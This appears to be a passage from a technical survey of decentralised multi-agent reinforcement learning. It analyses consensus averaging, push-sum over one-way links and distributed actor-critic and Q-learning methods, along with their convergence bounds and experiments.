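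In the second simulation, 10 agents moved around a square, each towards its own landmark. An agent's reward was minus its distance from the landmark, minus a penalty of 1 if it collided, and the total was multiplied by a random factor between 0 and 2 that differed between agents. The actors and critics were small neural networks with one hidden layer of 24 units, and the learning steps were constant, so the theorems didn't apply. Over 10 runs of 200 episodes, the decentralised teams did nearly as well as the central ones but learned slightly more slowly. Algorithm 2 seemed to do better than Algorithm 1, with higher returns and less variation between runs.

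These results support the claim that averaging can replace a central critic, but the network conditions were easy. A random graph with 38 links among 20 agents is connected roughly three times in four, so the agents rarely had to rely on links from different steps. The central versions in the first simulation use the same kind of small random feature set, so matching them doesn't show that the policies are close to the best possible. Neither simulation includes agents that learn without communicating. Such agents might also have done fairly well in the landmark task, where most of an agent's reward depends on its own position.

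## One-way links and which value the agents agree on

The shared critics of Zhang and colleagues need mixing matrices whose columns sum to one, at least in expectation. *A Communication-Efficient Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning* lists only three ways for agents to find such weights without central coordination. Two, Metropolis weights and pairwise averaging, need two-way links. The third, in which one agent at a time broadcasts to its neighbours, doesn't always bring the agents to the plain average.

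Radios of different power create one-way links, in which robot 1 may hear robot 2 without robot 2 hearing robot 1. A robot can still make its own row sum to one, because it chooses how to weight the values it receives. But it doesn't control the weights that others give to its value, which make up its column.

### The order of the messages changes the answer

When the rows of the weight matrices sum to one but the columns do not, uniform joint connectivity still leads to agreement, but the agreed value depends on the order of the links. Suppose agents 1 and 2 start at 0 and 1 and take turns listening, and the listener moves to the midpoint of the two values. If agent 1 listens first in each round, the values go from (0, 1) to (1/2, 1), (1/2, 3/4) and (5/8, 3/4), and both approach 2/3. If agent 2 listens first, both approach 1/3. The union graph over a round is the same in both cases, but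 neither order leads to the starting average of 1/2. The agent that sends first has more influence because it passes on its starting value before mixing in the other agent's.

The same thing happens to rewards. Suppose robot 1's rewards for clearing a shelf average 84 and robot 2's average 0, and both robots take one small learning step at the start of each round. If robot 1 always listens first, its rewards get a weight of 1/3, and both estimates approach 28 instead of the team average of 42. If robot 2 listens first, they approach 56. Critics trained this way would steer the policies towards a weighted sum of rewards, with weights set by the listening order rather than chosen by the designer.

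If the robots learn after every message instead, robot 1's weight alternates between 1/3 and 2/3, which averages to 1/2. The average is 1/2 only because the robots listen equally often. If robot 1 listens three times for each time robot 2 does, robot 1's rewards get an average weight of 1/4 even with a learning step after every message, and the estimates settle at 21.

Lin, Gupta and Liu (2021), in *Finite-Time Error Bounds for Distributed Linear Stochastic Approximation*, give a general account for linear updates, such as those of agents that estimate the value of a fixed policy from a few features. Let $\pi_i(t)$ be the weight that agent $i$'s value at step $t$ would have in the final agreement if learning stopped there. These weights satisfy

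$$\pi(t)^\top=\pi(t+1)^\top A(t).$$

The average of the agents' parameters, weighted by $\pi_i(t)$, then moves like the parameters of a single learner whose reward is $\sum_i \pi_i(t+1)\,r_i$. Under uniform joint connectivity and with shrinking learning steps, the agents always come to agree. To prove that their common estimate also converges, Lin and colleagues assume that the weights $\pi(t)$ converge, as they do if the network eventually settles down. The common estimate then converges to the estimate for a weighted sum of rewards, with weights that they call "uncontrollable".

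Without that assumption, the agents may agree on an estimate that never stops moving. Suppose the two robots learn once per round with step size $1/t$ in round $t$, and swap the listening order after 1 round, then after 2 more, then 4, 8 and so on. Their estimates get closer together but keep swinging between about 37 and 47. Lin and colleagues report that estimates failed to converge in simple simulations even when the mixing matrices changed periodically. That failure probably occurs only with constant learning steps, because a periodic pattern averages out when the steps shrink to zero, as it did for the robots that learned after every message.

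### How push-sum restores the average

In push-sum, the sender does the dividing. Each agent $i$ keeps a value $x_i$ and a weight $y_i$, which starts at 1. At each step it splits both equally among all agents that can hear it, including itself, and then adds up the shares it receives. If $d_j(t)$ is the number of agents that hear agent $j$, counting $j$, then

$$x_i(t+1)=\sum_j \frac{x_j(t)}{d_j(t)},\qquad y_i(t+1)=\sum_j \frac{y_j(t)}{d_j(t)},\qquad z_i(t+1)=\frac{x_i(t+1)}{y_i(t+1)},$$

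where the sums run over the agents that $i$ hears, including itself. The ratio $z_i$ is agent $i$'s estimate of the average. On the earlier schedule, with agent 1 listening first, agent 2 begins by sending half of its value and half of its weight to agent 1.

| After | Plain averaging | Push-sum values $x$ | Push-sum weights $y$ | Ratios $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
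| agent 1 listens | 1/2, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 3/2, 1/2 | 1/3, 1 |
| agent 2 listens | 1/2, 3/4 | 1/4, 3/4 | 3/4, 5/4 | 1/3, 3/5 |
| agent 1 listens | 5/8, 3/4 | 5/8, 3/8 | 11/8, 5/8 | 5/11, 3/5 |
| agent 2 listens | 5/8, 11/16 | 5/16, 11/16 | 11/16, 21/16 | 5/11, 11/21 |
| limit | 2/3, 2/3 | no limit | no limit | 1/2, 1/2 |

The values and weights never converge, because the agent that has just received a message holds about twice as much of both as the other agent. But each agent's ratio of value to weight converges to the true average, and in the long run the gap between the two ratios halves with each message, as it does in plain averaging.

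The values and the weights are multiplied by the same product of mixing matrices, $\Phi=A(t-1)\cdots A(0)$. These matrices are column-stochastic, and over time all the columns of $\Phi$ become nearly equal. Agent $i$ therefore ends up with about the same fraction $\varphi_i(t)$ of every agent's starting value and starting weight. So $x_i$ is close to $\varphi_i(t)$ times the sum of the starting values, and $y_i$ is close to $\varphi_i(t)N$. The fraction $\varphi_i(t)$ depends on the order of the links, but it cancels in the ratio $x_i/y_i$, which is close to the average of the starting values.

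Nedić and Olshevsky (2013), in *Distributed optimization over time-varying directed graphs*, used push-sum to minimise a sum of private cost functions over changing one-way links. Their method requires the union graph over every window of some fixed length to be strongly connected. With one-way links, agents may never agree if the windows needed for strong connectivity grow without limit. At every step, each agent must also know how many others hear it, but it doesn't need to know the graphs, the window length or the size of the team.

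The second requirement is awkward for one-way radio, because a receiver may have no direct way to tell the sender that it is listening. Wrong counts lead to wrong averages. If agent 2's first message gets lost, for example, half of its value and half of its weight disappear with it. What remains is a total value of 1/2 and a total weight of 3/2, so both ratios converge to 1/3. (Push-sum has variants that cope with lost packets, as *An Analysis Tool for Push-Sum Based Distributed Optimization* (2023) notes.)

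Agents that broadcast without knowing their number of receivers can't simply switch to a cleverer rule. Hendrickx and Tsitsiklis (2015), in *Fundamental limitations for anonymous distributed systems with broadcast communications*, prove that such agents can compute only a very restricted set of functions if they are anonymous and follow deterministic rules. A small example shows why the average is a problem:

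- In one team, A holds 0, and B and C hold 1. A hears B, while B and C each hear A and each other.
- In another team, A and A′ hold 0, and B and B′ hold 1. A hears B, A′ hears B′, B hears A and B′, and B′ hears A′ and B.

In both teams, every agent with a 0 hears exactly one 1, and every agent with a 1 hears one 0 and one 1. If all agents follow the same rule and know nothing else about their team, those that start with 0 go through the same steps in both teams, and so do those that start with 1. The two teams must therefore reach the same answers, even though their averages are 2/3 and 1/2.

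Even when the counts are right, push-sum can amplify learning steps. If nine others hear a robot, it keeps only a tenth of its weight at each step. If it hears nobody for three steps, its weight falls to a thousandth of what it was. Its value shrinks just as fast, so its ratio stays the same. But if it then adds a learning correction to its value, the ratio changes 1,000 times as much as it would have before. The correction still has the right effect on the team's total, so this does no lasting harm, but the robot's own estimate can be far off until it hears from others again.

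### Two actor-critic algorithms for one-way links

In *Distributed Actor-Critic Algorithms for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Over Directed Graphs*, Dai, Yu and colleagues (2023) adapt the method of Zhang and colleagues to one-way links. Their first algorithm is for a fixed network and their second for a changing one.

On a fixed, strongly connected network with a row-stochastic mixing matrix $C$, each agent has a constant influence $p_i$ on the final agreement. These influences sum to one and satisfy $p^\top C=p^\top$. In Algorithm 1, each agent learns its own $p_i$ and uses it to rescale its reward. The temporal-difference error becomes

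$$\delta_i=\frac{r_i-\mu_i}{N p_i}+Q(s',a';\omega_i)-Q(s,a;\omega_i).$$

When plain averaging made three robots in a line settle on 24 instead of 28, their influences were 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. Algorithm 1 would multiply the end robots' rewards (relative to their running averages) by 7/6 and the middle robot's by 7/9. The network then weights each reward by $p_i$, so $p_i$ cancels and every reward has weight $1/N$. The Q-values need no such correction because the network averages them with the same weights $p_i$ as the critics, and with linear critics this gives exactly the Q-values of the weighted average critic.

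To find $p_i$, each agent keeps a list of $N$ numbers, which starts with a 1 in its own place and 0 everywhere else. The agents average these lists with the same weights they use for their critics, and every list converges to $(p_1,\dots,p_N)$ at a geometric rate. So the agents don't need to know how many others hear them, but they need to know $N$ and have distinct labels. The method wouldn't carry over directly to a changing network, because the lists would converge to the influence of the agents' starting values, which may differ from the influence of rewards they collect later.

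Algorithm 2 uses push-sum for changing networks. Each agent holds a raw vector $x_i$ and a weight $y_i$, and updates the vector by

$$x_i(t+1)=\sum_j\frac{x_j(t)}{d_j(t)}+\alpha_t\,\delta_i\,\phi(s,a),\qquad \delta_i=r_i-\mu_i+x_i^\top\big[\phi(s',a')-\phi(s,a)\big].$$

Agent $i$'s critic $\omega_i$ is the sum above, before the correction, divided by the agent's new weight. The actor uses this ratio to update the policy, but the error $\delta_i$ uses the raw vector $x_i$. Using the raw vectors makes the proof simpler, even though they never converge. Push-sum preserves their total, and $\delta_i$ is linear in $x_i$, so their average behaves like a single central critic, as it did with doubly stochastic weights.

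The theorem for Algorithm 1 covers fixed, strongly connected networks. The theorem for Algorithm 2 covers changing networks whose union graph is strongly connected over each back-to-back window of length $B$. In both cases, if the policies are fixed, every agent's critic converges with probability one to the vector that a central learner would find. If the agents also update their policies, the policies converge to the same kind of resting points as in Zhang and colleagues, with the same error when the features can't represent the Q-function. Unlike in Zhang and colleagues, the network doesn't have to reduce disagreement at every step. In Algorithm 2, the links may also depend on the robots' positions, as long as those in each window connect the team.

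The proof for Algorithm 2 needs the raw vectors to stay bounded but doesn't fully justify this. Dai and colleagues cite an argument by Zhang and colleagues, which they say also works for column-stochastic matrices. But that argument relies on a contraction at every step, which a network that is only jointly connected doesn't provide. Applying the argument over whole windows instead of single steps would probably fix this, as it does for doubly stochastic weights.

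The simulations have much the same design as the first one in Zhang and colleagues, again with 10 weights per critic. On a fixed one-way network, Algorithm 1 reached the same long-run return as a central learner. Algorithm 2 ran on a network that switched between two graphs, neither of them strongly connected. The paper shows three agents' Q-values for one state and joint action, and these came to agree with each other and with the central learner's. In one randomly chosen state, the agents' policies were also similar to the central learner's.

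This is a fairer test of joint connectivity than that of Zhang and colleagues, whose random graphs were usually connected. But the test is small, and the paper doesn't report the team's return for the changing network. The test also had no team that used plain row-stochastic averaging, so the results don't show how much the corrections matter in practice.

In Algorithm 2, each agent sends its whole raw vector and its weight at every step, which is 11 numbers in this simulation. In *A Communication-Efficient Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, each agent instead picks one entry of its vector at random and sends only two numbers, that entry and a weight, however long the vector is. Each entry has its own push-sum weight because different agents may send different entries at the same step. The paper's theorem covers only fixed networks.

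### When unequal weights do less harm

Unequal weights are a serious problem when agents have different rewards. They matter less when all agents estimate the same thing from different experience, as in Stanković, Beko and Stanković (2021), *Distributed Value Function Approximation for Collaborative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Each agent acts in its own copy of the same decision process and can't see the others' states or actions. The agents learn off-policy, meaning they all estimate the value function of one target policy while following different policies. To correct for the difference, each agent multiplies its updates by the probability of the latest transition under the target policy divided by its probability under the agent's own policy. The agents then average their parameters over one-way links, using a weight matrix whose rows sum to one.

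The links may fail at random. The underlying graph must be strongly connected, and each of its links must have at least a fixed chance of working within every window of some fixed length, whatever happened before, so no window is guaranteed to connect the team. The network must also be independent of the agents' decision processes, and each agent's expected influence on the agreement must converge to some value $\bar\psi_i$.

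In the version that averages only the value parameters and learns on two timescales, the agents then agree and together reduce

$$\sum_i q_i\,\bar\psi_i\,J_i(\theta).$$

Here $J_i$ measures the error of the value estimate, with more weight on states that agent $i$ visits often, and $q_i$ is a factor the designer chooses. The convergence is weaker than in the theorems above, because it describes how the estimates behave in the limit of small constant step sizes and doesn't guarantee that a single run converges with probability one.

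If the features can represent the true value function, every $J_i$ is zero at that function, and the influences $\bar\psi_i$ don't affect the answer. If the features can't represent it, the influences affect which states the estimate fits best. A designer who knows the influences can cancel them by choosing $q_i$ proportional to $1/\bar\psi_i$. On a fixed network, the designer can also choose mixing weights whose columns sum to one.

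Stanković and colleagues also describe how to extend their methods to agents that all see the full state and every action but have private rewards. The agents then estimate the value function for the weighted reward $\sum_i q_i\bar\psi_i R_i$. This causes the same problem as in the two-robot example, which the designer can again correct using the factors $q_i$.

Unequal weights reduce noise almost as much as equal weights do. In the simplest case that Stanković and colleagues analyse, sharing multiplies the variance caused by noise by the expected sum of the squared influences. For the line of three robots, this factor is 0.347, compared with 0.333 for equal weights.

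Their simulations use a chain of 15 states that represents a highway with exits. In one, each of ten agents could visit only part of the chain and communicated with three others. One agent visited only states 6 to 11 but still learned a good approximation over much of the chain, which it could not do alone. In another experiment, where every agent could travel the whole chain, letting all ten communicate with one another improved the results only very slightly. The network was fixed in both experiments, so they don't test the random links that the theorems allow.

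### Finite-time bounds for push-sum

Dai and colleagues prove where the critics end up, but not how long they take to get there. Lin and colleagues prove a finite-time bound for a similar push-sum method when the policy is fixed and the learning steps shrink like $1/t$. Apart from terms that vanish faster, the bound on the mean squared error is a multiple of $(\log t)^2/t$ plus the running average of a further error. This further error, which goes to zero over time, arises because each agent computes its correction from its ratio, and the average of the ratios differs slightly from the average of the raw values. The result requires the union of the communication graphs over windows of bounded length to be strongly connected, but it does not require the agents' influences to settle.

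However, the bound is of little use for planning because it allows for networks on which disagreement shrinks by only a fraction $N^{-NB}$ per window, which is $10^{-50}$ for ten agents and $B=5$. Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that many of the constants are hard to compute.

The optimisation method of Nedić and Olshevsky has the same difficulty. Its error falls like $(\ln t)/\sqrt t$, and *An Analysis Tool for Push-Sum Based Distributed Optimization* later improved the rate to $1/\sqrt t$. But the constant in the original bound can be as large as $N^{2NB}$, or $10^{100}$ for the same ten agents. If at every step all agents have the same number of senders and receivers, the constant grows only polynomially with $N$. Push-sum's matrices are then doubly stochastic, so every weight stays at 1 and the method reduces to ordinary averaging.

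## How much a changing network slows learning

The finite-time bounds for push-sum are too loose to show how much a poor network slows a team's learning. Two-way links with doubly stochastic weights allow tighter bounds, but two such results for uniformly jointly connected networks differ widely. In the first, agents average and learn at every step, and the network multiplies the number of samples they need. In the second, agents average while collecting samples over a long period between updates, so the network mainly sets a minimum run length.

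### Averaging at every step

Doan, Maguluri and Romberg (2019), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Distributed TD(0) with Linear Function Approximation*, study agents that estimate the value of a fixed policy. All agents see the state, but each sees only its own reward, and they want the discounted value of the team-average reward. Agent $i$ holds a weight vector $v_i$ and estimates $V(s)\approx v_i^\top\phi(s)$. When the team moves from state $s$ to $s'$, the agent updates its weights by

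$$v_i(t+1)=\Pi\Big[\sum_j a_{ij}(t)\,v_j(t)+\alpha_t\,\delta_i\,\phi(s)\Big],\qquad \delta_i=r_i+\gamma\,v_i(t)^\top\phi(s')-v_i(t)^\top\phi(s).$$

Each agent mixes first, then applies a learning correction computed from the weights it held before mixing. The projection $\Pi$ moves the result to the nearest point of a fixed bounded set. Each agent outputs a running average of its past weights, in which larger learning steps count for more.

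The analysis makes the familiar network assumptions of uniform joint connectivity with window length $B$, doubly stochastic weights, and a positive lower bound on every weight in use. Two other assumptions are harder to meet. The bounded set must contain the solution $v^*$, the weights that a central learner would reach, so choosing the set requires knowing roughly where $v^*$ lies. Doan and colleagues say that only the proof needs the projection. The samples must also be independent draws from the policy's long-run distribution, but a moving robot's successive states are not independent. One way to get suitable samples is to take a single sample from the end of each of many long runs.

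Measure an agent's error by the expected squared difference between its value estimates and those given by $v^*$, averaged over states. With a constant learning step $\alpha$, the error after $k$ steps is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\frac{C_0}{\alpha k}+C_1\alpha\Big).$$

The first term falls like $1/k$. The second stays, so the estimates only reach a neighbourhood of the solution, which is smaller for smaller steps. With learning steps of $1/\sqrt{t+1}$ the error goes to zero, and the bound is

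$$\frac{C_0+C_1(1+\ln k)}{2(1-\gamma)\sqrt{k}}.$$

If all agents start with zero weights, the network affects these bounds only through

$$C_1=\frac{4L\,(L+N\sigma R)}{N\rho\,\big(1-\rho^{1/B}\big)}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the $B$-step contraction factor, $R$ is the largest distance from $v^*$ within the bounded set, and $\sigma$ depends on the features and the policy. $L$ is the sum of bounds on the agents' individual corrections, so it grows in proportion to $N$ and contributes one factor of $N$ to $C_1$. The rest comes from $1/(1-\rho^{1/B})$, the per-step version of the factor $1/(1-\rho)$ in the earlier bound on disagreement.

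When $\rho$ is close to one, $1/(1-\rho^{1/B})$ is about $B/(1-\rho)$. For networks that are never connected at a single step, Doan and colleagues set $\rho=1-1/(2N^3)$. This formula omits the lower bound on the weights, so it can't be right in general. For example, two agents that always give each other a weight of 0.001 have a contraction factor of 0.998, but the formula gives at most 0.94. For Metropolis weights, the earlier bound on squared disagreement gives $\rho=\sqrt{1-1/(2N^3)}$, which changes only a constant. The network factor is then about $4N^3B$, and $C_1$ grows like $N^4B$.

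These are worst cases. For the shuttle between two parked robots, the general formula gives a network factor of about 214, but using the true contraction factor of 1/2 gives 3.4.

How much a longer window slows learning depends on the step size. To reach a target error $\epsilon$ with a constant step, the agents can choose $\alpha$ in proportion to $\epsilon/C_1$. The bound on the number of samples is then proportional to $C_1/\epsilon^2$, so doubling $B$ doubles this bound. With steps of $1/\sqrt{t+1}$, which don't depend on the network, doubling $B$ roughly doubles the error bound at any given time, and returning to the original bound takes about four times as many samples. If the agents know enough about the features to choose a suitable multiple of $1/(t+1)$, the squared error of their weights falls like $(\ln k)/k$, still multiplied by the network factor.

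Adding agents never improves these bounds. All the agents observe the same state transitions, so a larger team doesn't average out the randomness in the next state.

A changing network also multiplies the sample bound for a method that searches for the best policy. *Convergence Rates of Average-Reward Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Randomized Linear Programming* (Koppel, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) gives a bound for $N$ agents that average tables over such a network. It is larger than the corresponding central bound by a factor of about $\sqrt N \cdot 8N^2B/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the smallest weight in use. With ten agents, $B=5$ and $\eta=1/10$, this factor is about 127,000.

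### One update per epoch

Maity and colleagues avoid this multiplication with variance-reduced diffused Q-learning (VRDQ). Their agents all face the same decision process with the same rewards, and each draws its own samples. One agent could therefore learn the task alone, with an error that falls like $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ samples of every state-action pair. The aim is for $N$ agents to do as well as one agent with $NT$ samples of every pair.

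The method uses the Bellman optimality operator, which turns one table of values into another:

$$(\mathcal T f)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}f(s',a').$$

The optimal table $Q^*$ is the only one that this operator leaves unchanged. Ordinary Q-learning moves towards $\mathcal T Q$ after every sample, using a single observed next state in place of the sum. Each move is therefore very noisy, and agents that want to stay in agreement have to communicate after every one. VRDQ makes fewer and better moves. It divides the $T$ steps into $K$ epochs of $H$ steps, and in epoch $k$ agent $i$ does the following:

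1. At each of the $H$ steps, it samples one next state for every state-action pair. The observed frequencies replace the probabilities $P$ and give it an estimated operator $\mathcal T_{i,k}$.
2. During the first part of the epoch, it also averages a table with its neighbours. It starts from $\mathcal T_{i,k-1}Q_{i,k}$, its current table after one application of the operator from the previous epoch.
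3. At the end, it moves its table once, to $Q_{i,k+1}=(1-\alpha)Q_{i,k}+\alpha\,d_{i,k}$, where $d_{i,k}$ is the result of the averaging.

Using the previous epoch's operator lets sampling and averaging run at the same time. It also helps the proof, because the samples used to form $\mathcal T_{i,k-1}$ have not yet influenced $Q_{i,k}$. For the same reason, the links may follow any suitable schedule that the samples do not influence.

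For changing networks, Theorem 2 assumes doubly stochastic weights and a $B$-step contraction factor $\rho$ below one. Uniform joint connectivity with Metropolis weights provides both. With probability at least $1-p$, every agent's final table then satisfies

$$\|Q_i-Q^*\|_\infty\;\le\;\frac{\|Q_{i,0}-Q^*\|_\infty}{NT}+O\!\left(\frac{r_{\max}\sqrt{\ln(NT)\,\ln(2|S||A|T/p)}}{(1-\gamma)^{2.5}\,\sqrt{NT}}\right),$$

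where $r_{\max}$ bounds the rewards, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and the norm is the largest error of any entry. Up to logarithms, the error is of order $1/\sqrt{NT}$, as it would be if one learner had all the samples.

The network doesn't appear in this bound because the error from incomplete averaging shrinks much faster than the sampling error. Suppose an action succeeds half the time and three robots each try it 100 times. One robot's estimate of the success rate is typically off by 0.05, and the average of the three by 0.029. Only more samples can reduce this sampling error, and reducing it a hundredfold takes 10,000 times as many. The averaging error falls by a factor $\rho$ with every window, so it drops below the sampling error after a number of windows that grows only logarithmically with $N$ and $T$.

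The method would probably still work with private rewards, though Maity and colleagues don't state this result. All agents start from a table of zeros and put every change through many rounds of averaging before applying it, so their tables stay close together even if their rewards differ.

### What the network still costs

The number of epochs and the number of windows of averaging per epoch are, apart from rounding,

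$$K=\frac{c\,\ln(NT)}{1-\gamma},\qquad m=\frac{\ln\!\big(CN\sqrt{T(1-\gamma)}\big)}{\ln(1/\rho)}.$$

The theorem doesn't give the constants $c$ and $C$, although $c$ must be above 1 because the step $\alpha$ is about $1/c$. Each agent communicates for $KmB$ steps in total. With ten agents, $B=5$, $\rho=1/2$ and $\gamma=0.9$, this gives:

| Steps $T$ | Epochs | Rounds of averaging in VRDQ | Rounds when averaging at every step |
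|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $138c$ | $c\,(6{,}900+1{,}000\ln C)$ | 100,000 |
| 10 million | $184c$ | $c\,(12{,}200+1{,}300\ln C)$ | 10 million |
| 1 billion | $230c$ | $c\,(19{,}100+1{,}700\ln C)$ | 1 billion |

Each communication round here means sending a whole table, because every entry gets a new sample at every step. If $C$ is at least 1, a run 10,000 times as long needs less than three times as much communication.

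The averaging also has to fit into the epochs, so the run must last at least $KmB$ steps, a minimum that depends on the network. With $\rho=1/2$ and both constants set to 1, 100,000 steps is easily enough. With the worst-case factor for ten agents and Metropolis weights, $\rho\approx0.99975$, the minimum is about 39 million steps. The theorem gives no guarantee for shorter runs, though incomplete averaging would probably still help.

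Maity and colleagues describe the communication as polylogarithmic in $T$, meaning that it grows like a power of $\ln T$, and they note that $B$ may depend on $N$. The contraction factor usually depends on $N$ as well, and the two can get worse together. Suppose one courier robot visits $N-1$ parked robots in a fixed circuit, one per step, and the two robots in contact always meet halfway. The window length is then $B=N-1$. If $z_t$ is the value that the courier and its partner hold after meeting $t$, then

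$$z_t=\tfrac12\big(z_{t-1}+z_{t-N+1}\big),$$

because the parked robot has kept its value since the courier's last visit. For $N=3$ this is the shuttle, where the gap halves at every step. For large $N$, disagreement shrinks by a fraction of only about $4\pi^2/N^3$ per step. In the long run, a hundredfold reduction takes about 146 steps with ten robots and 117,000 with a hundred.

With $\gamma=0.9$ and both constants set to 1, VRDQ's minimum run time for this courier team is roughly 24,000 steps with ten robots and 72 million with a hundred. The larger team needs a tenth as many samples per robot for the same accuracy, but it must run about 3,000 times as long before the guarantee applies. Adding couriers would probably help such a team more than adding parked robots.

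### The test of VRDQ and its limits

Maity and colleagues tested VRDQ on a small grid world with 10 states, 5 actions, rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and 100,000 steps. Larger teams had lower final error. With 100 agents and long enough epochs, the shape of the network made no visible difference to convergence. Maity and colleagues report no run on a changing network, so the experiments support the theorem for fixed networks but do not test Theorem 2.

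The bound is not very informative for a problem of this size. Q-values in the task cannot exceed 10, and with ten agents and a failure probability of 0.01, the bound's main term is 5.4 times an unknown constant. With 100 agents, it is 1.8 times that constant.

Sampling is a bigger obstacle in practice. At every step, each agent draws a next state for every state-action pair, which requires a simulator that can start from any state. A warehouse robot, for example, only sees what follows from its current state. The method also needs a table covering every state-action pair, which is impractical for joint actions. Maity and colleagues leave function approximation and sampling from a single trajectory to future work.

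### Neural critics and "global convergence"

The distributed neural policy gradient that Dai and colleagues published in 2025 also combines shared critics with private policies, but both are neural networks. Between policy updates, the agents run many steps of nearly the same critic update as in distributed TD(0), again with independent samples and a projection. Each agent then improves its policy using its own critic and a batch of samples.

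The main theorem establishes global convergence, whereas the linear methods are only guaranteed to reach local optima. Global convergence here means that the expected gap between the team's return and the best possible return, averaged over the policy updates, goes to zero. This requires the batch size and the numbers of policy updates, critic steps and neurons all to go to infinity. The bound shrinks very slowly as the network's width, its number of neurons, grows. The critic multiplies the sum of its $M$ neurons by $M^{-\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is above 1/2. For $\kappa$ up to 1, halving the width term in the bound takes at least 256 times as many neurons.

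The theorem also assumes that infinitely wide critics can represent the true Q-function of every policy the team passes through, as well as a function that compares the best policy's behaviour with the current one's. This excludes many cooperative tasks. Each neuron sees the state and the action of only one agent, so the critic is a sum of terms that each depend on one agent's action. For two agents with actions $a$ and $b$, any such sum satisfies

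$$f(a,a)+f(b,b)=f(a,b)+f(b,a).$$

In the earlier game where two agents could get stuck at a reward of 1, the left side is $2+1$ and the right side is 0, so the theorem doesn't apply.

A more basic problem is that the scaling makes very wide critics produce only values close to zero, whatever the rewards are. The projection keeps each critic's parameters within some distance $r$ of their starting point, so the outputs of any two allowed critics differ by at most $2rM^{1/2-\kappa}$. This bound goes to zero as the critics get wider, and so do the starting outputs. The policies use the same scaling, so very wide ones choose all actions with nearly equal probability. Disagreement between such critics hardly matters, and the critic bound contains neither the window length nor the contraction factor. As printed, then, the theorem seems to have little bearing on useful learning on a changing network.

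The experiments are more encouraging. Six robots had to reach a destination quickly without colliding, while their communication network alternated between two graphs. Their return came close to that of a central method that computes exact policy gradients and converges to the optimum. Over 4,000 updates, their probabilities of moving forward from the start also approached those of the central method. Larger batches gave better results. The experiments did test learning on a changing network, but a single small task can't show how the result depends on the window length.

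### Trading samples for messages

VRDQ reduces communication by sending full tables rarely, but agents can also send less each time. In *Consensus-based Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Random Access Network Optimization* (2025), agents share their rewards instead of their critic parameters. Reaching accuracy $\epsilon$ this way requires sending on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ numbers, compared with $d\ln(1/\epsilon)$ for an earlier method that shares critics with $d$ parameters. Ignoring constants, with $d=1{,}000$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, sharing rewards takes 100 numbers and sharing critics takes 2,300. At $\epsilon=0.01$, the counts are 10,000 and 4,600, so sharing rewards reduces communication only when critics are large and the required accuracy is modest. It also means that agents can't keep their rewards private.

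In *A Communication-Efficient Decentralized Actor-Critic Algorithm* (Ren, Bastianello and colleagues, 2025), each agent takes $\tau$ local training steps between exchanges. The method needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^3$ samples and $1/(\epsilon\tau)$ rounds of communication to get close to a stationary point, where the policy gradient is nearly zero. The paper lists several methods with linear critics that need about $\ln(1/\epsilon)/\epsilon^2$ samples and $\ln(1/\epsilon)/\epsilon$ rounds. Ignoring constants, at $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\tau=10$ the new method needs a million samples and 10 rounds, while the linear-critic methods need about 46,000 samples and 460 rounds.

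That could be a good trade for robots that have a simulator but rarely meet. However, Ren and colleagues assume a fixed, connected network. Using every link once takes two steps on the shuttle and a full circuit with a courier, so each round would take longer and saving rounds would matter more. Unlike agents in the other methods, each of theirs sends only its copy of the whole team's policy parameters.

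## Averaging policy parameters

With a shared critic, robots agree on how good each action is, but each still learns its policy from its own actions. If they all need the same skill, such as driving round a shelf, they may learn it faster by also averaging their policy parameters. Joint connectivity can still make the parameters agree, but the agreed policy may not be good, because averaging the parameters of two good policies can produce a bad one.

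### Shared and private parts

In *Learning to Coordinate in Multi-Agent Systems*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021) present Coordinated Actor-Critic, which splits each agent's policy parameters into a shared part $\theta_i^s$ and a private part $\theta_i^p$. Neighbours average the shared part, which must have the same length for every agent, but do not exchange the private part. Either part can be empty, so the method covers policies from fully private to fully shared.

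The setting and the critic are those of Algorithm 2 in Zhang and colleagues, except that $J$ is now the discounted team-average reward. Agent $i$ again holds weights $v_i$ for a linear value function and $\lambda_i$ for a linear model of the team's reward. One step works as follows:

1. The team draws a state from the long-run distribution of its current policies, and the agents act and observe the next state.
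2. Each agent averages $v_i$, $\lambda_i$ and $\theta_i^s$ with its current neighbours.
3. It corrects $v_i$ and $\lambda_i$ using its own reward, and projects both onto bounded sets.
4. It computes $\hat\delta_i=\bar R(s,a;\lambda_i)+\gamma V(s';v_i)-V(s;v_i)$ and moves both parts of its policy by $\alpha\,\hat\delta_i\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i(s,a_i)$.

The network must satisfy uniform joint connectivity over back-to-back windows of length $B$, and its weights must be doubly stochastic, with every nonzero weight at least $c$. The earlier bound on the contraction factor for plain averaging then applies. The shuttle between two parked robots meets these conditions.

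### What converges, and how fast

For a run of $T$ steps, Zeng and colleagues set the actor's step in proportion to $T^{-3/5}$ and the critic's in proportion to $T^{-2/5}$. Let $\bar\theta^s$ be the average of the shared parts and $\bar g^s$ the average of the agents' gradients $\nabla_{\theta_i^s}J$. The main theorem states that

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb E\Big[\sum_i\|\theta_i^s-\bar\theta^s\|^2+N\|\bar g^s\|^2+\sum_i\|\nabla_{\theta_i^p}J\|^2\Big]=O(T^{-2/5})+O(\varepsilon_{\text{app}}+\varepsilon_{\text{sp}}).$$

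The three terms on the left measure disagreement, the slope of $J$ in the shared part, and its slope in the private parts. The critics' squared error also falls like $T^{-2/5}$. To bring these quantities down to $\epsilon$, apart from the two constant errors, the team needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-5/2}$ samples. (The abstract of one version gives $\epsilon^{-3/2}$, which doesn't match the theorem.)

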